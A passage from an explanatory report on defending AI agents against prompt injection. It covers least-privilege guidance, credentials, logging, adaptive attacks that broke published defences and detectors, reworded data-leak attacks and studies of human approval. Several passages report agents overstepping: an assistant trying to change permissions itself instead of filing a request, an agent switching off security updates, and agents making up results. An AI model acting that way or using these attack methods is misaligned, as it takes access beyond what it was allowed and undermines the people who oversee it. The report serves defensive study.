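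Some newer systems reportedly lose almost no task performance on AgentDojo. *AgentSys* completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, and *The LLMbda Calculus* claims that its own system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security while matching the undefended agent's task completion. These results come from the teams that built the systems, and *AgentDyn* criticises this kind of benchmark. The results are good evidence that a firm can have this kind of security without giving up half of its predictable tasks, but weaker evidence about open-ended work, where the 57% is a best case.

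*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing information-flow methods also slow agents down substantially, which is a problem when users expect a quick answer. A firm needs accurate labels too. Costa and colleagues could use an email's sender and recipients to work out who may read it, but documents in a shared store may have no such list. If the firm has accidentally let every employee open the salary file, labels based on those permissions would let the assistant send it to any of them.

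## The view that agents should get few privileges and only low-risk tasks

A mail assistant that cannot open the salary file cannot send it to anyone, whatever labels the file has. Six government cyber security agencies recommend restricting agents in this way in joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

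CISA (2026) lists its partners as the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All but the Canadian agency also worked on the 2025 guidance on AI data security.

The agencies also recommend ranking instructions by source, filtering inputs for injections and training models on attacks. But they want organisations to assume that an agent may still behave unexpectedly, and to limit the damage in advance. They suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

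### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and give an invented example of each.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In one example, an organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now use the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work. An attacker may also impersonate an agent by stealing the secret key or token it logs in with. This is easier when several agents share a key or when the key never changes.

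An example of design and configuration risks is an agent that sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The organisation has added a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up, then reuses the result. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions. The agent is also poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches them too.

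Behaviour risks are cases in which an agent acts in ways its owner did not expect. In the agencies' example, an agent that installs software patches can write to files across the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, even though the insider is not in the IT group. Unexpected behaviour can also occur without a malicious person. For example, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Removing the patching agent's access to the logs would solve the first problem. The second is harder to solve by removing access, because an agent that manages updates needs some control over them.

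In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

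Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which separate agents handle planning, retrieval and execution. A small flaw makes them pass the same unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. A firm with a single mail assistant has fewer connections, but it could still install a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's.

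In one example of an accountability risk, several agents approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused the error. Repeating the request may not help, because an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

### Whose login the agent uses

*Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The six agencies want each agent to have a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys. They also want organisations to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it.

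The mail assistant could log in to the document store in three ways.

| Login | What the assistant can open | Whose name the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own | Everything the employee can open | The employee's |
| A shared service account | Everything the account can open, perhaps every employee's files | The service account's |
| The assistant's own, on the employee's behalf | Only what the firm lets the employee delegate | Both the employee's and the assistant's |

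An agent that uses the employee's own account at least stays out of other employees' files. But the log cannot show whether the employee did something, the agent did it on request, or the agent took an unexpected route, as Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, points out in FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. If the agent uses a service account, the log does not show which employee made the request.

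The third arrangement allows the firm to narrow the assistant's access further. Let U be the actions the employee may take, A the actions the firm has approved for the assistant, and T the actions this task needs. Under least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, the assistant may take only the actions in

U ∩ A ∩ T

The employee may be entitled to read the price list, and the firm may have approved the assistant to do so. But the assistant does not need the list to find a delivery date, so it should not be able to open it during that task. The firm will find T, the set of permissions the task needs, the hardest set to define. Its system has to decide T before the model reads any outside mail, as CaMeL does with its plan.

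Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without the user's password. The service issues a token, a digital pass that the program presents with each request. Vuppala recommends two extensions. OAuth Token Exchange records both the user and the agent, and Rich Authorization Requests let a token cover one action on one resource instead of a broad permission. The organisation still has to decide what its employees may delegate, and the system that receives the request has to enforce that decision.

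He illustrates this with Emily, a fictional employee who wants to view a customer's dashboard.

1. Emily asks the company's assistant for access. The system takes her identity from her login and checks that she works on that customer's account.
2. The assistant shows her the exact request it will submit, and she confirms it.
3. The system records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the assistant does not use it.
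4. The designated approver signs off. A separate service then grants the access, using a login that the assistant never sees and details from the stored record, not from the assistant.

The assistant's login can check permissions but not change them, so the application refuses if the assistant follows an instruction to skip the approval and grant the access itself, whether the instruction came from Emily or a planted document.

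### Credentials that expire

Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use a service. NIST notes that firms often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a key has no expiry date, a thief can use it until someone notices. The six agencies recommend replacing such keys with credentials that expire when the job is finished, and granting extra rights only when an agent needs them.

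For the delivery question, the firm's system could issue one token that lets the assistant search the employee's mailbox for five minutes, and another that lets it send one message to the warehouse. Neither token would work for someone who found it in a log the next day. To protect tokens during those five minutes, NIST suggests Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key. The program has to use the key to prove that the token belongs to it, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

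These measures protect against credential theft, but they don't stop a planted email from steering the assistant while it holds a valid token and the right key. The firm then relies on the token's limited permissions to contain the damage. The agencies therefore also want a central system to check every request against the organisation's policy when the agent makes it.

A firm also has to secure credentials that it never gave to the agent. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten login it finds elsewhere in the firm's systems.

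### Where the agent may send data

Some practitioners restrict the network addresses an agent can contact. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that his agents can communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended strict lists of permitted addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the practices can also apply to firms that deploy agents.

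A list of permitted network addresses would not be enough for the mail assistant, because the list has to include the mail server, which will deliver to anyone. The firm also needs a list of permitted recipients, which the mail server should enforce. The firm should also check what else the permitted services can do, since EchoLeak got data out through a permitted service. The six agencies name outbound network traffic as an action that may need human approval if a mistake would have serious consequences.

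### Keeping records and undoing damage

The agencies recommend logging prompts, tool calls, retrieved information, decisions and changes to an agent's privileges. After the price-list attack, a good log would show the employee's request for a summary, then the delivery notice entering the context, then a document search that the employee had not asked for. An investigator would then know where to look, though the log would not prove that the notice caused the search. The log would also contain copies of confidential text, so the firm would have to restrict access to the log.

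The agent should not be able to change the log. The agencies advise organisations to hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga advises relying on records from the system that receives an agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. This also helps when a vendor runs the agent and holds the record of its steps, because the organisation still has the logs of its own document store and login system.

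A firm that notices something wrong must be able to stop the agent quickly. If the agent has its own identity, the firm can disable it and leave the employee's account working. If the agent uses a shared service account, the firm might have to shut out other software too.

The agencies also want organisations to be able to reverse an agent's actions, and to classify those actions by likely impact and reversibility. An unwanted edit is fairly harmless if the document store keeps earlier versions. An organisation can't take back an email that a stranger has read, so it could delay outgoing messages for a few minutes or require approval before sending them.

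### The mail assistant before and after

Here is one way to apply these controls to the firm's assistant.

| Permission or control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shared service account | Its own, acting for one employee at a time |
| Credential | Permanent key in a configuration file | Token for one task that expires within minutes |
| Mailbox | Read and delete mail in every mailbox | Read mail in the requesting employee's mailbox |
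| Document store | Read, change and delete every file | Read approved folders, which exclude salaries, price lists and contracts |
| Web | Fetch any address | Fetch a short list of sites through a monitored gateway |
| Sending mail | Write to anyone without approval | Write to the warehouse; other recipients need the employee's approval |
| Calendar | Create and change events | Read the employee's events |
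| Log | Names only the service account, and the assistant can edit it | Names the employee and the assistant, and the assistant cannot edit it |
| Stopping the assistant | Replace a key that other software also uses | Cancel the assistant's identity |
| Undoing its actions | No reliable method | Recall delayed messages before they leave; no write access to files |

After these changes, the stranger's delivery notice can still reach the model and may still fool it. But the document search will not find the price list, and the assistant needs the employee's approval to message the stranger. It also cannot delete the firm's documents by mistake.

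The warehouse could still receive a false delivery date, as it could with CaMeL. The employee's mailbox may contain prices, contracts and personal details, so the assistant still handles sensitive data. If the firm followed the agencies' advice strictly, it would probably keep the assistant out of most employees' mailboxes and let it sort mail at a general enquiries address.

### Standards in late 2026

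Firms can build much of this with existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, told NIST in March that the systems that agents rely on for detailed access decisions were "still maturing".

In February, NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for advice on how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It also asked how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. An employee might be entitled to see each source but not the combined result. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

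NIST then published ten principles in October, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) and summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, organisations should be able to trace every agent to whoever launched it, keep its access minimal and temporary, and record its actions in a log that reveals tampering. They should also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to demonstrate working examples and then publish a practice guide, but in November the demonstration project was still being planned.

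Another NIST project will adapt SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) put the volume on agents last in the release order, with the whole series due to be final in 2027.

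The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are already available, but they cover only part of the problem, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they are voluntary. The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They count a prompt injection as an instruction, so a leak caused by a planted email would fall outside the definition. Mitiga's co-founder also criticises their list of things to monitor because it omits logins and tokens, which give a deployed agent its access. He sells security services, but the omission matters to any firm whose agent runs on a vendor's servers.

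### The objection that restricted agents are not worth having

An agent needs access to be useful. When NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, it said that agents' usefulness "is constrained by their ability to interact with external systems and internal data" (quoted in Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*). If a firm's assistant cannot open contracts or price lists, an employee preparing an offer for a customer has to do the confidential part of the job, which may be most of it.

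Booth and colleagues propose studying agents that analyse security information and act on it, which they say would carry elevated risk because the data is sensitive. They also propose studying agents that develop and deploy software. Much of this work would not be low-risk, and NIST is trying to make it safer instead of advising against it. The six agencies themselves write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

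The agencies reply that the restriction should last until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Until then, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends that organisations start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, keep testing them, and gradually widen their access and independence, reducing both after a failure.

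This reply is sensible for a firm with little experience of agents, since the firm can learn from mistakes that do little harm. However, the agencies do not say what test result would justify moving to sensitive work. They also admit that current evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A firm could therefore wait a long time for proof that an agent is ready.

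The guidance is also less strict than its headline advice. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend human approval as well as agreement between several agents, which suggests they expect some organisations to use agents for such actions. The low-risk rule therefore seems more reasonable as a default, with exceptions that someone in the organisation has to justify.

The agencies do not estimate how much value an organisation would lose by following their advice, and the loss will depend on the task. With the permissions in the table, the firm's assistant can still check whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date and tell the warehouse, but it can no longer look up what the firm charges its customers.

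## Whether trained resistance holds against attackers who adapt

If a firm could trust its model to ignore planted instructions, it could let the mail assistant open price lists and contracts again. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a single injection attempt against its model Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. But researchers have broken other defences with reported attack success rates close to zero, succeeding in more than nine attempts out of ten. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose their attacks.

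### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs a stored set of attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. This takes little effort and allows models to be compared on equal terms. But the attacks were written before the defence existed, often against older models, and the developer may have trained on similar ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely. An overfitted model is still partly useful in most settings, but not in security, because a real attacker will look for attacks that were not in that data.

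In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack for it. The attacker, who may be a person or a program, repeatedly tries a text, sees how the system responds and revises the text. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, following an old rule in computer security that a design should hold even against someone who has studied it. Such a test can prove that a defence is breakable but not that it is secure, since other attackers might succeed where these failed.

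Researchers had already learned this from image recognition. Teams published defences against doctored pictures at leading conferences, and other teams regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks.

### Defences that failed

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight defences for agents, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and training on examples of attacks. Half of the 100 test cases were attempts to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half were attempts to steal data.

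Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested. With defences in place, the original attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded only 5% of the time on average against an agent built on the model Llama3-8B. Adaptive attacks raised this to 87%. A detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks on that agent caught 10% of the adaptive ones.

These results are weak evidence about today's products because both models were small and the researchers had full access to their inner workings and tested each defence alone. The results do show that a low success rate in a fixed test is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

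Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection in October 2025. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

| Defence against injection | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks text by its source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
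| Repeating the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |

They also attacked four detectors. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless mail. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of the tasks, while the human testers together solved them all.

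Nasr and colleagues say that their paper does not measure how hard a defence is to break. Their attackers had generous budgets, and their program could see how confident each detector was. The trained defences had also learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave real protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI and Google now train their models in a way closer to this, so SecAlign's failure does not show whether their models would resist. In Google's own adaptive tests, which are more relevant, attacks still worked 42% of the time on average after training.

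### What happened when the public attacked

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early one, in which participants' goals included making an agent disclose another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later competition that focused on indirect injection. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

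Each participant controlled one passage that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attempt succeeded if the passage made the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

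Developers can fairly cite that range as evidence that training helps. The best model was 17 times as hard to break as the worst, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its resistance. Resistance seemed to depend more on which company had trained the model, which suggests that training makes a considerable difference.

Still, attacks succeeded against every model, and even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When the researchers tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, between 44% and 81% succeeded. Attacks that had worked on one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

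Unlike a stranger writing to the firm's assistant, the participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. They did not test attackers who plant several messages over time. They also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some models easier to fool.

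In June, Willison (2026) wrote about a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. He accepted that the way developers train their models seems to make injection much harder. He still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

Statistics support his caution. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.05%, but only for attackers like the ones who tried. A case from August shows why that condition matters. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. By the same reasoning, the true rate should have been below about 0.4%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*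 (Heaton, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for this system that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but several successes in a handful of tries would be very unlikely if the true rate were 0.4%.

### Where the figure of 96% comes from

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim found that an attacker who tries three wordings succeeds about 96% of the time. They gave an agent a fake secret, told it to protect the secret and asked it to summarise a web page. When the page contained an open instruction to send the secret out, an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, never did so in 200 trials. When they presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, it succeeded 40% of the time overall, and every time with two of the versions.

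Rahman and Kim took one of the two most successful versions, rewrote it five ways and ran each rewrite ten times. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. They then calculated how often a random choice of three rewrites would include at least one success, but didn't test sets of three directly.

Their published figures fit five rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0%. There are ten ways to choose three rewrites from five. Nine of the ten choices include a rewrite that always works. The remaining choice consists of the 60% rewrite and the two that never work, so it succeeds 60% of the time. The average is

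(9 × 100% + 1 × 60%) / 10 = 96%

The figure, which comes from 50 trials with one model, therefore describes an attacker who starts from a text already known to work on that model. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around different ideas, the attack failed in all 130 trials. They also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which resisted in all 48 valid trials. Safeguards around the model may explain this, but Rahman and Kim could not determine the cause.

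The result matters more as evidence that fixed tests can mislead. No obvious attack succeeded against GPT-4o, but some attacks succeeded when they sought the same leak in different words. An earlier SecAlign model, trained to resist injection, blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with reworded ones. A list of permitted destinations stopped all the reworded attacks, as did splitting the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. The list does so by definition, because it blocks every message to an address not on it, including legitimate ones.

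### The newest figures from developers

Developers publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Many now use Gray Swan's tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several of these tests, including a public bounty, among the outside checks on the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. Schneier (2026) quotes the card's comparison with other companies' models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) report figures from OpenAI's own tests of its models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide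 Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's own public tracker, which launched in December.

| Model | Whose test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's card, shared benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's card, shared benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic's card, shared benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's card, shared benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
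| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, indirect attacks | Average per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own, indirect attacks | Average per attack | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The number of attempts probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures, 3.77% and 20.0%, though the attacks differ too. Anyone comparing two vendors' figures needs to check for such differences first. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, its automated attacker, but the figure for indirect attacks is more relevant to a firm whose agent reads outside mail.

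Resistance also depends on the kind of software through which the agent acts. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent worked in any of 129 scenarios.

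These are large improvements. But the benchmark in Anthropic's card draws on 1,130 stored attacks, as TechFeed notes. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models could barely improve any further. The test is still fixed, even if it allows fifteen tries and skilled people wrote the attacks. Rehberger's attack worked in Claude Code with Opus 5, the model that scored 2.0%.

Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, which makes its tracker more independent than a vendor's card, although it also works for the developers it ranks. The other Anthropic models were close behind Gemini, while Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers may therefore have far less trained resistance to rely on. Even the top score is in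 some dispute, because the security vendor PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach* as the only benchmark known to have got attacks past Gemini 4 Carbon, which doesn't fit well with Gray Swan's 2.5%.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

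1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A stranger who sent the firm's assistant one email a day would make 100 attempts in just over three months. After 500 attempts the chance would be above 99%.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The other rows use the figures from VentureBeat and Schneier.

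| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, shared benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, shared benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, because agents are more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. Take an extreme case in which an agent always falls for the attack in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. In a randomly chosen scenario, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success. Making 100 attempts in the same scenario leaves that chance at 1%, because repeating the attack never changes the result. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence.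 Safeguards also help, and they reduced the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. Rahman and Kim's five rewrites succeeded 52% of the time on average, so at least one of three independent tries would succeed 89% of the time. With three different rewrites, the figure rises to 96%, because the attacker never repeats a wording that has already failed. An attacker who learns from each failure may do even better, and none of the rates in the table reflect this.

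The firm's records also do not show how many attempts an attacker has made, because the attacker can practise on a separate copy of the same product and send the firm only the email that worked. But a vendor that notices an attack can train against it or block it for all its customers at once.

### False facts instead of planted orders

All these tests concern agents that do what an attacker wants, usually because of a planted instruction. In July 2026, researchers described a different problem, called agent data injection, in which false facts can mislead an agent whose defences check only for planted instructions.

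Like the supplier's false bank details, an email that falsely cancels Thursday's delivery could mislead the assistant, which might then tell the warehouse not to expect a lorry. Developers can't simply train the model to disbelieve outside mail, because the assistant's job is to learn facts from it. A human clerk might make the same mistake, though one who knew the supplier might telephone to check.

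Other attacks fall between stating a false fact and giving an order. Rehberger never told Claude Code to do anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that one successful attack mainly redefined the terms of the task. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious tools that a user installs by mistake. The tool's description leads the agent to pass on the user's request or the conversation so far, as if the tool needed them, without openly ordering it to leak anything. An attacking model learned to write such descriptions by practising on simulated users. The study found that neither detectors nor models trained to resist injection gave enough protection. The trained models also became worse at choosing ordinary tools, whereas Google had reported no noticeable loss of ability from its own training.

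Adaptive tests rarely cover attacks that give an agent false information, and it is hard to define a pass for them. A tester can count how often an agent sends a secret to a stranger, but can only judge whether it should have believed an email about a delivery by considering what else it could have checked.

### What result would settle the question

The developers claim that training makes attacks rare and expensive, but a success rate alone cannot show whether attacks are expensive. A good test would give skilled attackers a current model with all its product safeguards, an explanation of those safeguards, several months to work and the offer of a large prize. The testers would then publish the money and hours spent before the first attack that worked repeatedly. If that cost kept rising with each generation of models until it exceeded what a thief could gain from an ordinary firm, the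 developers would have made their case for ordinary work. Their claim would fail if new models could still be broken within days by attacks as cheap as the $10 injections that worked on Gemini 2.0.

Some people want the system to stay safe even when the model is fooled. Failed attacks cannot refute their position, because no test covers every possible text. Changing their minds would probably take a guarantee about the model itself, comparable to the one a parameterised query gives a database, and nobody has one. Without it, many years of failed attempts by well-funded attackers might persuade some of them, since much of the trust in modern encryption rests on a similar record.

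Their own designs should also be tested against attackers who adapt. If informed attackers could make an agent like CaMeL send data that its policies forbid, even with the policies and labels set correctly, the main argument for building agents that way would fail. Rahman and Kim's split between planner and reader stopped every attack they tried, but their agent took only one step, while the firm's assistant takes several to answer one question about a delivery.

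## Whether human approval and narrow permissions work in practice

Safeguards that do not rely on the model often depend on a person. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve a message to an untrusted address, and the six agencies want human approval for high-stakes actions. An administrator also has to keep the mail assistant's permissions narrow as its work changes. Most of the evidence on how well people do these jobs comes from coding agents, because their developers can record how programmers answer each approval request.

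### How often people approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed.

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are approving requests carelessly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved about 99% of the requests it received. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to slip in a request that they ought to refuse.

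Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more other requests.

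Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable.

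In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

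| Who decided | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so getting fewer requests did not make them more careful. Yan added people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison weaker than it appears in the table. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, which is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how well they supervise an agent.

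Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money. Their task was also easier in one respect than that of a real user, who might see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one, because seven of the 18 actions they saw were unrequested.

### What the request shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed the command but not what it would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they cannot show how often approval prevents them.

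Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Practitioners considered an action's risk and whether it fitted the task, but time pressure and trust in the agent also affected how closely they reviewed it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action can be reversed. They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

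An approval request from the firm's mail assistant could read "Send email?" or "Send the price list to an external address found in a delivery notice?" The second gives the employee a reason to refuse. Neither would help against agent data injection, since the employee may believe a false delivery date too. Researchers have also shown that attackers can mislead the people who authorise an agent's actions.

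### Asking only about irreversible actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer stops reading, which results in "more oversight and the worse outcome". Yan's results cast some doubt on this, but her participants answered about ten requests in a few minutes, and a reviewer who sees five in a day might do better.

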